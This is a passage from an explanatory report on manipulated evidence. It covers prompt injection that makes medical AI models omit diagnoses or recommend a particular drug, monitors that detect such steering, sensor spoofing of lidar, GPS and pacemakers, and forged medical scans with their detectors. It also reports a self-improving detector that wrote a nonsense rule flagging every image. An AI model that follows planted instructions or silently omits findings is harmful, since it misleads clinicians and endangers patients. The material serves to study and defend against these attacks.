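Step-by-step reasoning gave mixed results. When Zhang's team had the models assess the colour, flow, source and amount of blood before deciding whether there was bleeding, accuracy under attack rose from 42% to 67% for Qwen 2.5-VL but fell from 50% to 37% for o4-mini-high. These figures come from only ten clips. The models also got many of the intermediate steps wrong, and Zhang's team concludes that the planted text disrupts perception before the final decision. That is possible, but the text might instead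 determine the verdict first, and the model might then generate steps that fit it.

More reasoning had similarly uneven effects on how models handled false claims. GPT-5.4 gave up fewer of its correct answers (36.1%, down from 39.6%), but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave up more (54.0%, up from 37.5%).

Giving a model a search tool helped more. On a set of especially hard questions, it cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's failure rate from 81.5% to 16.1%, though the smaller Flash-Lite model still failed on 40.7%. Search brings in evidence that the attacker doesn't control, unless the attacker has also altered the documents it finds. It is suited to checking general medical claims, but it can't verify a patient's history, such as whether the woman with the cough ever had a lung operation.

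### Training and monitoring

Developers can also train a model to ignore planted instructions. *SecPO* (2026) describes such training for Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. Although the training used only instructions planted in text, it also protected the model against instructions in images. In tests where attackers tried to extract private information or misuse software tools, no attack succeeded against the trained model, even with up to 1,600 attempts. Success rates were 77% to 100% against the original model and one with an earlier defence. The training barely affected accuracy on questions about ordinary documents, which was 95.2%, compared with 96.0% before.

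This is probably the most encouraging result on prompt injection, because it suggests the weakness isn't permanent. But the tests weren't medical, and they measured only whether the model carried out injected commands. A model could pass them all and still treat a false laboratory result or a pen mark as valid evidence.

Other defences try to catch planted text or limit the harm it can do. Filters that check text before it reaches the model detect 60% to 80% of injection attempts, according to figures that Hauke and colleagues cite. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends checking where retrieved documents came from and running models in a restricted environment. A restricted environment would limit what a manipulated model could do to other systems, but it wouldn't correct a false summary shown to a doctor.

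Hauke and colleagues looked for signs of manipulation inside the model. Each layer of a model's network produces long lists of numbers as it runs. The team used a second model to translate some of these into sentences. A third model, which did not see the patient's record, then judged from the sentences whether something had steered the answer. The team compared this with having the same model judge from the answer alone.

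In one test, 50 discharge letters contained a planted instruction that made Gemma 3 27B leave diseases out of its summaries. The judge flagged 49 of the 50 cases using the translated sentences but only two using the answers. Two physicians who read a sample of the answers also flagged almost none of the omissions, which is unsurprising because a fluent summary gives no sign of what is missing. Among 50 letters without planted text, the judge wrongly flagged one using the translated sentences.

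Those figures give a likelihood ratio of 49, much higher than the ratio for a radiologist who suspects a forged X-ray. Because the test used only 50 clean letters, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 10%, which would reduce the ratio to roughly 10. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a hospital doesn't normally have when it uses a commercial model over the internet.

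The judge mostly failed to detect another form of planted instruction, which Hauke's team used to make Gemma recommend a particular blood-pressure drug. Gemma recommended the drug in all 50 cases, and its answers read like ordinary medical advice. The judge flagged seven of the 50 when it read the translated sentences and none when it read the answers.

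## How can a sensor be made to report something false?

A child who wants to stay home from school can hold a thermometer against a hot-water bottle. The thermometer gives the bottle's temperature correctly, but the parent takes it for a fever. Other sensors can mislead in the same way, because a sensor measures a physical quantity and a person or program infers its cause. Any other source of that quantity can produce the same reading. An accelerometer, for example, detects movement when a tiny suspended part shifts, but sound can also shake that part. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"; Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers on attacks against vehicles' sensors and defences against those attacks. Some of those papers describe sounds that made sensors register motion that never happened.

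Spoofing of this kind alters no file, so even a correctly signed reading with an accurate provenance record can be false.

### False laser echoes

Lidar is a good example because its measurement is so simple. Each pulse of infrared laser light travels to the object and back, so the distance is half the path:

d = ct / 2

Here t is the time until the echo arrives and c is the speed of light, about 0.3 metres per nanosecond (a billionth of a second). An echo after 200 nanoseconds means something is 30 metres away. If a false pulse arrives after 100 nanoseconds and the lidar accepts it, the lidar records an object at 15 metres. Usually 10 to 20 times a second, the lidar repeats the measurement in many directions and builds a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture made of the measured points. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that the lidar accepts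 false pulses because they reach it through the same physical channel as real echoes.

An injection attack adds points to a lidar's scan where there is no object. A device that only records the lidar's pulses and sends them back can't make an object appear closer than the device is, because its signal can't return sooner than a reflection from the same spot. To make the object appear closer, the attacker has to predict when the next pulse will leave, which is possible if the lidar scans in a fixed pattern. Many newer lidars randomize their pulse timing to prevent interference from other lidars, which also stops attackers from predicting the next pulse.

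A removal attack makes a lidar lose the echoes of a real object by overwriting them with stronger light. The object's points then move elsewhere or become scattered noise. Some removal attacks don't depend on predicting the pulses, so randomizing the pulse timing doesn't stop them.

Early injection attacks were too weak to fool a complete driving program. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes attempts to replay recorded false points against Baidu Apollo, an open driving system. Apollo never detected an obstacle, because a real car covers a much wider angle and returns many more points than the attacks produced. Researchers later injected far more points, with *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) reporting 140 carefully arranged points in 2020, 4,200 in 2023 and 16,000 in 2025. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) cites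 attacks that altered 99% of the points across 83 degrees, or removed nearly all of them across 80 degrees, which is more than a fifth of a full circle.

### Mirrors

An attacker can also mislead a lidar with a mirror, without sending any light. If a pulse hits the mirror, bounces onto a wall and returns the same way, the lidar calculates the wall's position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line. With the mirror 5 metres away and the wall 4 metres from the mirror, the lidar records an object 9 metres away, behind the mirror. A mirror can also hide an object by deflecting pulses that would otherwise have hit it.

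Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tested both effects outdoors. They parked a car 4 metres from a half-metre traffic cone and put a mirror between them. The cone disappeared from the point cloud at every mirror angle they tried. The driving software, Autoware, then marked the cone's position as free space because it treated the redirected pulses as echoes from the road.

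To create the phantom, the researchers placed mirrors at the corner of a junction. With a small reflecting area, the software detected an "unknown" object. With larger areas, it reported a car, first with 65% confidence and then with 74%. When the researchers had the software drive at 8 km/h, the vehicle stopped for the phantom in every successful attack. It stopped well before the turn, partway through it, or abruptly near the end, depending on the angle of the mirrors.

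The collisions in this study happened only in a simulator, where the car braked for the phantom and the car behind ran into it. All three reported mirror arrangements led to a collision, but this depends partly on how the simulated following car drives. The team showed that a hidden cone was missing from the software's map, but didn't let the software drive towards the cone to test whether the car would hit it.

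Mirrors are a problem for any defence that relies on recognising the lidar's own pulses, because the returning light did come from the lidar and bounce off a surface in the scene. As with a photograph of a painted rash, the system draws a wrong conclusion from an authentic measurement.

### Misleading a vehicle about its own position

Vehicles also use lidar to work out where they are. Software shifts and rotates each new scan until it lines up with the previous one or with a stored map, and treats the best-fitting shift as the vehicle's own movement. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DisorientLiDAR*, write this calculation, called scan matching, essentially as follows:

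choose R and t to minimise Σ wᵢ × |R pᵢ + t − qᵢ|²

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are matching points in the two scans, wᵢ is the software's confidence in the match, R is the rotation and t is the shift.

Suppose the vehicle is standing still, and 30% of the matched points belong to a false wall that has moved 1 metre closer since the last scan. Those points would look the same if the vehicle had moved 1 metre towards a stationary wall. The other 70% show no movement. If all the points count equally and only forward movement is possible, the best fit is the average, so the software estimates that the vehicle has moved forward 0.3 metres. Real programs discard matches that are too far apart, so a wall that jumps a long way between scans has little effect.

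In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata's team attacked the lidar on a moving ground vehicle and measured the error in its estimated position with three scan-matching programs. Removing points from the scans caused errors of 4.2, 6.1 and 8.4 metres, and injecting a false wall caused errors of 2.8 to 4.8 metres. For comparison, the team cites an estimate that a car on a local road touches the lane line after drifting 0.29 metres. But the vehicle estimated its position from lidar alone, which makes the attack much easier. In simulations, the errors were usually below half a metre where buildings and other features stood in many directions, because the untouched part of the scan was enough to find the right position.

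*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) overcomes much of that protection by moving the false wall towards and away from the vehicle. A flat wall or a corner works better than a curved wall because it pushes the position estimate consistently one way, whereas a curved wall produces errors in many directions, which partly cancel. The team simulated attacks from 100 places along each of three recorded routes, and counted an attack as successful if the position error reached 3 metres. A stationary false wall succeeded in 22.8% of cases and a moving one in 87.2%. Two of the three programs tested also used motion sensors, but combining sensors in the ordinary way was not enough to prevent the attacks. The team found that explicitly comparing the sensors' readings exposed most attacks.

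The physical test used a sensor unit like that of a small robot, in an indoor space with many features. The success rate was close to 100% for all three programs. However, the 100 trials behind each rate appear to be repeated runs of the software on the same recorded measurements, with different random starting values, so they are weaker evidence of reliability than 100 separate attacks would be. The method requires a lidar with a known scanning pattern, and the team expects it to work less well on newer lidars.

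Lao and colleagues instead hid real features by covering roadside objects with material that absorbs infrared light, so the lidar received no echo from them. All three matching models they tested became less accurate because each relied heavily on a few distinctive places.

### What detection models accept

False points affect obstacle detection only if software takes them for an object. *ATLAS* measured how often this happens with nine detection models. It used 195 recorded drives, each about 20 seconds long, from a public dataset by the robotaxi company Waymo. Each attack either added a copied vehicle, typically 15 to 20 metres ahead, or deleted the points around a real one. Attacks lasted 3.2 seconds, with pauses of the same length between them.

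The table gives results for six of the models. The phantoms are parked vehicles made of 500 to 1,000 points, and the removals delete about 90% of the points across 60 degrees. Accuracy is a standard detection score, from 0 to 100, measured on unaltered data.

| Model | Scans used at once | Accuracy | Phantoms accepted | Real vehicles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
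| LoGoNet (with camera) | 1 | 68.6 | 37% | 68% |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 37% | 71% |
| CenterPoint-4f | 4 | 69.1 | 45% | 59% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

The team concludes that more accurate models handle missing points better but accept more phantoms. But the number of scans seems to matter more than accuracy. DSVT is almost as accurate as MSF-8f but accepted far fewer phantoms, and giving CenterPoint four scans instead of one raised the share of phantoms it accepted from 32% to 45%. When a more thorough attack deleted every point across 20 degrees, all nine models missed at least 94% of the targets.

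LoGoNet, which also uses camera images, still accepted 37% of the phantoms as real. Those images presumably showed an empty road, because *ATLAS* describes changes only to the lidar data. In most tests, at least a fifth of the accepted phantoms had a confidence above 0.7, so ignoring low-confidence detections would not have removed them all.

The team blames a common training method in which developers paste vehicles from one scene into others to give the model more examples. A pasted vehicle may violate the physics of a real scan, for instance by not blocking the view of objects behind it. A model trained this way may learn to accept vehicles that don't fit the scene. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The team gave a single-scan model a memory of earlier scans, found that it accepted slightly more phantoms, and argued that accumulated errors alone could not explain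 the increase. Training the same model with and without pasted vehicles would be a better test.

### From a false reading to an accident

For an attack to work, the false detection must also change how the vehicle drives. Zhang, Luo and colleagues trace the error through the stages of a typical driving system and find that many published attacks might fail at one of them.

The first obstacle is fusion, in which software combines data from several sensors. A car erased from the lidar data may still be visible to the camera. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in the review, researchers had evaluated only four against combined sensors. Fusion does not guarantee protection, however, because a single camera shows an object's direction well but its distance poorly. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes an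 attack that exploits this by placing false points in the same direction as a real car but at a different distance, so that they seem consistent with the camera image. In the physical tests, the target car moved in some trials, but the victim and the spoofing device stood still.

The software then tracks objects by linking detections from one scan to the next, which smooths out brief errors. If an attack works on 90% of scans, independently each time, the chance that it works on ten in a row, or about a second of scanning, is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Tracking can help an attacker who creates a phantom object, because the software may continue to track it through a few missed scans. It makes hiding a real car harder, because the software also continues to track the car for a while after it stops being detected.

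The software then predicts where each object will go and plans a path. A phantom far ahead gives no reason to brake hard, while a nearby one is difficult to fake because a real object at that distance would return a dense cluster of points. An attacker can get around this with a phantom that appears farther away but seems to be moving into the vehicle's path. Details of the driving system can also block such attacks. Apollo, for example, doesn't predict the movement of objects that are barely moving, so an attack that makes a parked car seem about to pull out would fail against it. Misreading a stop sign may have no effect if the vehicle's map already includes the sign.

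Errors can also grow as they pass through the system. Zhang, Luo and colleagues showed this with recorded driving data and simulated faults. When they made the detector alternate between "car" and "motorcycle" for half a second, the tracker dropped the car's history and the system stopped predicting its path. Delaying the lidar data by one second made the system miss a vehicle 10 metres ahead. An error of less than a metre in the vehicle's estimated position made the system predict that another car would accelerate towards it.

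The strongest physical evidence comes from Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. By their count, no earlier physical test had involved a vehicle travelling faster than 5 km/h. Starting from 110 metres away, they attacked the lidar of a car driving at 60 km/h and hid an object from it at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres from the object, the distance they say it needs to brake. The car takes 5.4 seconds to cover those 90 metres, so the attack outlasts any brief memory of the object in the tracker.

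A second version of the attack targets lidars that mark their pulses to recognise their own echoes. It worked every time until the car was 40 metres away. If the car detected the object at that point, it would probably still have room to stop.

In a separate test, a vehicle controlled by Autoware failed to detect a mock parked car and hit it. That test ran at only 5 km/h on a private road at night, according to the project's website. The table shows how much of the evidence comes from physical tests.

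| Attack | Physical test | Simulation or recorded data only |
|---|---|---|
| Laser hides an object | Car at 60 km/h; software-driven vehicle at 5 km/h hit a mock car | |
| Mirrors create a phantom | Software-driven car at 8 km/h stopped | Collision with a following car |
| Mirror hides an object | Parked car failed to register a cone | |
| Laser shifts the estimated position | Moving ground vehicle | |
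| Moving false walls shift the position | Sensor unit indoors | Outdoor routes |
| Phantoms and removals in *ATLAS* | | Nine detection models |
| Changed labels, delays and small position errors | | Tracking and prediction failures |

Nobody in these studies made a software-driven vehicle crash at normal road speed. Such a crash may still be possible, since safety is an obvious reason not to try it. But the vehicles that hit or stopped for something ran Autoware in controlled surroundings, and a commercial robotaxi with more sensors and different software might react differently.

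### False satellite signals

Satellite navigation systems such as GPS have the same weakness on a much larger scale. A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. If a transmitter on the ground imitates those signals closely enough, the receiver calculates a false position. In a gradual attack, the false signals start out synchronized with the real ones and slowly take over, so the calculated position drifts without an obvious jump. Jamming, a cruder attack, drowns out the signals and leaves the receiver without a position.

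According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, spoofing is usually accurate only to within metres, and many vehicles check satellite positions against other sensors. This limits its use for steering a car out of its lane. These limits matter less for aircraft and ships, because one transmitter can affect many of them and an error of several kilometres can persist at sea without causing an immediate collision.

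India's civil aviation minister told parliament in December 2025 that some flights had reported spoofing near Delhi airport while using satellite-guided procedures to approach one runway. The crews switched to contingency procedures. Flights to runways with ground-based navigation aids continued normally.

The consequences have been harder to establish at sea. The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah in May 2025, and the maritime data company Windward considered satellite interference the likely cause because the ship's reported track contained impossible jumps. The track shows that the receiver's position was wrong, but not whether the crew relied on that position. In June 2025 the tankers *Front Eagle* and *Adalynn* collided near the Strait of Hormuz during heavy interference, but the energy ministry of the United Arab Emirates attributed the collision to a navigational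 misjudgement.

### Interference that looks like a heartbeat

Sensors inside the body can also pick up false signals. A pacemaker measures the heart's voltage, only a few thousandths of a volt, through a wire that ends in the heart. If it detects a natural beat, it withholds its own pulse. An implanted defibrillator measures the same voltage and gives a shock if the rhythm is dangerously fast. The wire also works as an antenna, so radio waves can induce a voltage in it that resembles a heartbeat.

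In *Ghost Talk* (2013), Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues used deliberate interference from 1 to 2 metres away in open air to stop pacemakers from pacing and make defibrillators deliver shocks. A false heartbeat can therefore deprive a patient of a needed pulse, and a rapid series of them can cause an unneeded shock. When the team put the devices and wires in salt water, which imitates the body more closely, the interference worked only within about 5 centimetres, so an attack from across a room looks much less realistic than the open-air result suggests.

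Later researchers have used electromagnetic interference against other sensors. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe experiments that disrupted drones' motion sensors, and the same method produced the 16,000 false lidar points of 2025. In the lidar case, the attacker sent no false light, because the interference acted on the electronics after the point where light becomes an electrical signal.

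## How well does software detect forged scans?

The software used to forge a scan may leave traces in its pixels. A forgery detector is a program that looks for these traces to estimate whether an image is forged. The best detectors are right more than 90% of the time on images from the generators used in their training, well above most radiologists' scores. They do worse on images from new generators, and two of them flagged more than half of the authentic X-rays in an unfamiliar collection as forged.

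### What detectors look for

A scan, like any image, can be broken down into waves, from broad ones that carry the outline of the body to fine ones that carry edges and grain. The strengths of these waves make up the image's frequency spectrum. Many generators build a large image by enlarging a smaller one, which can leave a regular pattern that is invisible in the image but shows in the spectrum. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CTForensics*, found that the spectrum of authentic CT slices faded smoothly towards the fine waves. Generated slices had streaks and uneven amounts of fine detail, which differed from one generator to the next.

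Scanners leave traces too. In a camera, some points on the sensor are slightly more sensitive than others, so every photograph carries the same faint pattern, which investigators can use to link a photograph to a camera. Raciti, Guarnera and colleagues (2026), in *The K-Space Signature*, looked for an equivalent in brain MRI. Their method compares a scan's spectrum with the average for authentic scans:

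signature = ln(1 + |F(scan)|²) − average of ln(1 + |F(authentic scan)|²)

F is the Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves. Subtracting the average removes much of the anatomy that all brains share and leaves traces of the scanner or generator. The signatures of two GE scanner models were almost identical, with a similarity of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the similarity between GE and Siemens signatures was about −0.76. The synthetic scans resembled Siemens ones, and the team suggests that the generators learned this from their training data. If so, a generator can partly copy a scanner's noise.

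Another approach, which *HexMIL* (Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) describes, is Back-in-Time Diffusion, which needs no labelled forgeries. It uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The method runs one of these steps on a scan and measures the error in the result, because altered areas tend to give different errors from the rest. It works well on added tumours but struggles with removed ones, because the tissue that replaces them is statistically close to healthy tissue.

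A detector can also look for implausible anatomy. For *MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), medical experts wrote a guideline covering image texture, anatomy and disease. For example, an added brain tumour might have noise that doesn't match its surroundings, or cause none of the swelling that a real one would. Errors like missing swelling should survive compression better than faint noise does.

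MedForge-Reasoner, a vision-language model trained using the guideline, marks a suspicious region, explains what is wrong with it and then gives a verdict. The explanations didn't improve detection. A version that gave only a verdict was right 99.4% of the time, compared with 99.2% for the full model. The marked regions were imprecise, with an average overlap score of 0.31, where 1 is a perfect match.

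### Why methods for photographs transfer badly

Forgery detection methods that rely on a camera's fixed noise pattern will not find it in the same form in a CT image. Each pixel in a photograph depends mainly on one spot on the sensor, whereas each X-ray measurement in a CT scan affects a whole line of pixels, so computing the image spreads the detectors' noise across it. The hospital's choice of a sharp or smooth reconstruction changes the noise again. Methods that compare colours cannot be used on CT slices because the slices are grey.

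*Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2025) evaluates detectors with MedForensics, a dataset of 116,000 ultrasound, endoscopy, microscopy, MRI, CT and X-ray images. Half are synthetic, made by twelve generators. Seven existing detectors trained on the dataset had average accuracies between 60.5% and 71.8%, even though two of them were designed for medical images. The team's own detector, DSKI, averaged 91.6%. It adapts a general image-and-text model by adding components that pick up fine texture and noise.

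DSKI also beat three specialists, who judged 50 authentic and 50 synthetic images of each type in their field. On the same kinds of image, a radiologist scored 72.3% to DSKI's 89.8%, a pathologist 74.1% to 95.8%, and a gastroenterologist 68.5% to 92.0%. But DSKI had trained on thousands of images from the same generators, and each field had only one human reader.

Some detection methods developed for photographs also work on CT scans. The CTForensics dataset contains 75,990 CT slices. Its training set has 23,000 authentic slices and 23,000 made by one generator, and its test set includes slices from that generator and nine others. FreqNet, a method for photographs that analyses the frequency spectrum, averaged 86.5% across all ten generators. Several other methods scored almost 100% on the generator used in training but about 50%, no better than guessing, on some of the others.

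### Known and new generators

A forger can choose a generator that the detector's developers never used. The table compares accuracy on known and new generators.

| Detector | Known generators | New generators | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSKI | 91.6% | 86.6% | One generator of retinal images |
| CTForensics team's detector | 100% | 95.6% | Nine CT generators |
| Ordinary network, trained on CTForensics | 100% | 58.1% | The same nine |
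| MedForge-Reasoner | 99.2% | 93.9% | Four of ten image editors |
| K-Space Signature | Over 99% | 55% to 100% | All generators but one |

The MedForge-Reasoner figure probably overstates the detector's accuracy on new editors, because the test also included forgeries from the six known editors. The K-Space Signature range comes from a deliberately hard test, in which each version trained on scans from only one manufacturer's scanners and forgeries from only one generator.

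Accuracy can fall even when a detector still separates forged from authentic images. A detector gives each image a score and calls it forged if the score exceeds a threshold. One version of the K-Space Signature gave every new forgery a higher score than any authentic scan, but its accuracy was only 55% because many forgeries scored below the threshold. The CTForensics team's detector had a similar problem with images from the generator MedSyn, where its accuracy was 80.8%. Moving the threshold would fix this, but a hospital can't know where to put it without examples from the forger's generator.

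A larger training set may not help if it lacks variety. In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) argue that detectors of AI-generated pictures do badly on images from new generators because their training covers too little of what generators can produce. They search for generated images that are hard to detect and add them to the training set. In *Out-of-distribution AI-generated image detection with zero-phase deconvolution for residual whitening*, Pilavcı, Mallet and colleagues (2026) instead remove regular noise patterns before training, so that the detector can't rely on one generator's fingerprint. This improved detection on unfamiliar generators by 12.6% on average.

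### Whole images and small edits

A generator that makes a whole scan may leave traces throughout it, but an edit like those in CT-GAN changes only a small part of a real scan. K-Space Signature tested only wholly synthetic scans. Its method would presumably miss a small edit, because nearly all of the scan would still carry the real scanner's signature.

The CTForensics results are mixed. The team's own detector scored 89.8% on CT-GAN's tumour edits and 91.1% on edits made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, compared with an average of 97.0% on whole images from the other new generators. But FreqNet scored about 98% on both sets of edits. The authentic slices came from one collection and the edited slices from another team's test set, so a detector could have scored well partly by telling the collections apart.

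The HexMIL study avoided this by comparing altered CT scans with untouched scans from the same collection. Its main dataset, M3DSynth, contains 8,577 altered scans in which three generators added or removed lung nodules. The study also used the CT-GAN dataset. HexMIL cuts each slice into small overlapping squares, learns how much weight to give each square, and then weights the slices in the same way. Its training labels show only whether a scan has been altered, not where.

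The team trained HexMIL on one generator at a time and tested it on the other three. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen altered scan scores higher than a randomly chosen authentic one. HexMIL's AUC ranged from 84.2% to 99.3% and averaged 92.0%, compared with 82.9% for the next best method. The point HexMIL weighted most was inside the altered region 70.6% of the time. These results are probably the most relevant evidence about an attack like CT-GAN, but all the scans came from one research collection, and the team says they still have to test scans from other centres.

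Trained software may have less trouble than people detecting removed lesions. MedForge's detector, MedForge-Reasoner, was 99.2% accurate on both added and removed lesions, whereas the warned radiologists in CT-GAN missed nearly all the removals. When the team left added lesions out of the training, the detector still scored 93.4% on them. The dataset, MedForge-90K, has 30,000 authentic images, 30,000 with an added lesion and 30,000 with a lesion removed. It includes chest X-rays, brain MRI slices and retinal photographs, and covers 19 diseases.

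### False alarms on authentic scans

A detector must also accept authentic scans from hospitals, machines and software that its developers never used. In *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence*, Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues (2026) tested this by simulating the checks that a research archive might run on submitted chest X-rays. They trained a simple classifier on authentic X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and synthetic ones from one generator. They used 3,000 other NIH images to set a threshold that should flag about 5% of authentic X-rays.

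The classifier flagged 4.8% of new authentic NIH images, as intended. It detected every forgery from the known generator and 93.5% of those from a new one. But at the same threshold, it also flagged 59.4% of 957 authentic X-rays from Indiana University's Open-I collection. A version built on a medical image model flagged 15.9% of them, still three times the intended rate.

The classifier may have learned to recognize NIH X-rays as much as forgeries. A much cruder program using only six simple pixel statistics caught more than half of the forgeries while flagging 2.2% of the NIH images. Such statistics can differ between collections for reasons unrelated to forgery.

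Moderate JPEG compression was just as damaging, causing the classifier to flag 82% of authentic NIH images as forged. Resetting the threshold on compressed images reduced this to 6.5%, but the classifier then caught only 48.6% of the new generator's forgeries. Training on processed images raised the average detection rate for the new generator by about 15 percentage points across 13 kinds of processing.

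MedForge-Reasoner has a similar weakness. *MedForge-RSI* (Chen and Feng, 2026) tested it on 1,000 authentic and 1,000 forged images from the original project's test set, and it wrongly rejected 46% of the authentic ones. The images were clean and the forgeries came from the same ten editors, so distortion and unfamiliar editors can't explain the gap from the original 99.2%. Shahriyar and colleagues ran it on 300 authentic NIH X-rays, and it flagged 59% of them as forged. These later figures seem a safer guide to how it would perform in a hospital.

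Chen and Feng then had the detector improve itself without retraining. In each of 20 rounds, it reviewed its errors on 40 labelled images and wrote notes and small analysis programs to use later. Changes had to pass a test on separate images. The process greatly reduced false alarms, but the detector also missed more forgeries. Some of its programs were nonsense, including one that classified every image as fake because the rib angles were "too dense". A hospital using this method would also need images already known to be authentic or forged.

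The table gives the likelihood ratio of an alarm in each of these tests.

| Detector and test | Forged images flagged | Authentic images flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier, NIH X-rays | 93.5% | 4.8% | 19.5 |
| Simple classifier, Open-I X-rays | 93.5% | 59.4% | 1.6 |
| Simple classifier, compressed NIH X-rays, new threshold | 48.6% | 6.5% | 7.5 |
| MedForge-Reasoner, clean images | 99.2% | 46.2% | 2.1 |
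| MedForge-Reasoner, distorted images | 95.9% | 77.9% | 1.2 |
| After self-improvement, clean images | 86.4% | 10.7% | 8.1 |
| After self-improvement, distorted images | 82.2% | 41.2% | 2.0 |

Radiologists' suspicions had a likelihood ratio of about 4.5 in two of the earlier experiments. A detector's alarm is therefore stronger evidence than a radiologist's suspicion if the detector is well calibrated, and weaker if it is badly calibrated.

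### General language models as detectors

Chatbots are not very reliable at telling whether an X-ray is genuine. RSNA reports results for GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on the same X-rays that Tordjman's radiologists judged. The models' accuracy ranged from 57% to 85% on the set with GPT-4o's images and from 52% to 89% on the set with RoentGen's. GPT-4o missed some of the images it had generated, but detected far more of them than Gemini and Llama did.

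Tests of newer models have not shown a clear improvement. On MedForge-90K, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.2%, Gemini 3 Flash 61.9%, and two large Qwen3-VL models 53.2% and 55.8%, although their prompts described typical signs of forgery. Two-thirds of the test images were forged, so a program that called every image forged would have been right 67% of the time.

In *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 57.7% at telling synthetic scans from real ones, where guessing would have given about 50%. The researchers counted only the 899 images for which it had correctly named the tumour type and viewing plane, so it could interpret the images it was scored on. GPT-5.5 now has a successor.

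The weakness of general models probably comes from their training, not the type of model. MedForge-Reasoner is a small Qwen3-VL model, and after training on forgeries it far outscored larger Qwen3-VL models on the same test. General models learn mainly to recognise what a picture shows, and faint noise is usually irrelevant to that task.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that a hospital network screens 100,000 scans, of which 10 are forged. These are invented figures, but forgeries would have to be far more common to change the conclusion. A detector with a sensitivity of 95% catches 9.5 of the 10 on average. If its specificity is also 95%, it wrongly flags 5% of the 99,990 authentic scans, or about 5,000. The share of alarms that are right is then:

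9.5 / (9.5 + 4,999.5) = 0.2%

The table shows what happens if the specificity improves and the sensitivity stays the same.

| Specificity | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 99% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 99.9% | 100 | 9% |
| 99.99% | 10 | 49% |

Staff could perhaps investigate 100 alarms by finding earlier scans or repeating a few examinations. They couldn't do this for 5,000, and would probably start to ignore the alarms. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but also let more forgeries through.

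Only a large test could show that a detector was good enough. A detector that flagged none of 3,000 authentic scans could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 0.1%. Establishing a specificity of 99.99% would take about 30,000 authentic scans with no false alarms, and the result would apply only to similar scanners and processing.

A detector that judges a CT scan one slice at a time, as those in CTForensics do, has many chances to raise a false alarm. The scans in the CT-GAN experiment averaged 224 slices. If a detector had a specificity of 99.9% per slice and its errors were independent, it would flag at least one slice in 20% of authentic scans. Errors on neighbouring slices are likely to be related, so the true figure would be lower, but a detector's accuracy on slices can still greatly overstate its accuracy on whole scans.

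### Where detectors are still useful

Detectors are more useful where forgery is more common or someone already has a reason to suspect it. Suppose an insurer's investigators examine 1,000 disputed images, of which 100 are forged. A detector with 95% sensitivity and specificity would flag 95 forgeries and 45 authentic images, so 68% of its alarms would be correct. That would justify asking for the original file or contacting the hospital, but not accusing anyone. With MedForge-Reasoner's likelihood ratio of 2.1 on clean images, only 19% of the alarms would be correct. Investigators should therefore first test a detector on authentic images from the same source. They also need the original file where possible, because a compressed copy or a photograph of a screen may have lost the traces of forgery.

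A journal could use detectors in a similar way. An editor who gets an alarm can ask the authors for the original images before deciding anything, and no patient is waiting for a diagnosis. But figures in manuscripts have often been resized and compressed, so a clean result doesn't prove that an image is authentic.

An archive that collects images for research can look at a whole batch. If somebody submits 1,000 synthetic X-rays, a detector that catches 93.5% of them will flag about 935, compared with about 50 in an authentic batch of the same size. That would be overwhelming evidence if the archive knew how many authentic images of that kind the detector normally flags. But the Open-I results show that the detector could flag nearly 600 images in an authentic batch from another hospital, so the archive would have to ask where the images came from.

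Automatically rejecting scans could also distort the archive's collection. Shahriyar and colleagues combined their detector with an automated check of image quality. Together, these excluded 28.8% of authentic NIH X-rays but let through 152 of 5,000 forgeries. The quality check accepted 83% of standard X-rays but only 48% of those taken from the front, usually with a portable machine at the bedside. Patients too ill to go to the X-ray department would therefore be under-represented.

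### How forgers can use a published detector

A GAN's generator is trained to make images that its discriminator, a kind of forgery detector, classifies as real. Someone with a copy of a published detector could use it as the discriminator and train a generator until its images pass. Forgery detectors, like other classifiers, are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. Chen, He and colleagues released MedForge-Reasoner with its code and dataset, and they acknowledge that others could use it to make forgeries harder to detect.

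Shahriyar and colleagues' classifier missed 323 of the new generator's 5,000 images, or about one in 15. A forger with a copy of the classifier may not need to train anything, because they could generate images until one passed, which would take about 15 attempts on average. The team found that selecting images did not help a forger without that access. When another AI model chose the 20 most convincing images from 1,000, one or two passed both the quality check and the detector, compared with two for a random choice. The other model's criteria for a realistic X-ray evidently had little to do with what the detector measured.

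Keeping a detector secret therefore offers some protection, at least until a forger can submit images repeatedly and learn which ones pass. But secrecy prevents outside researchers from finding failures like the one on Open-I, and a patient or doctor accused of forgery would have no way to challenge the detector's result.

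## What does a digital signature on a scan prove?

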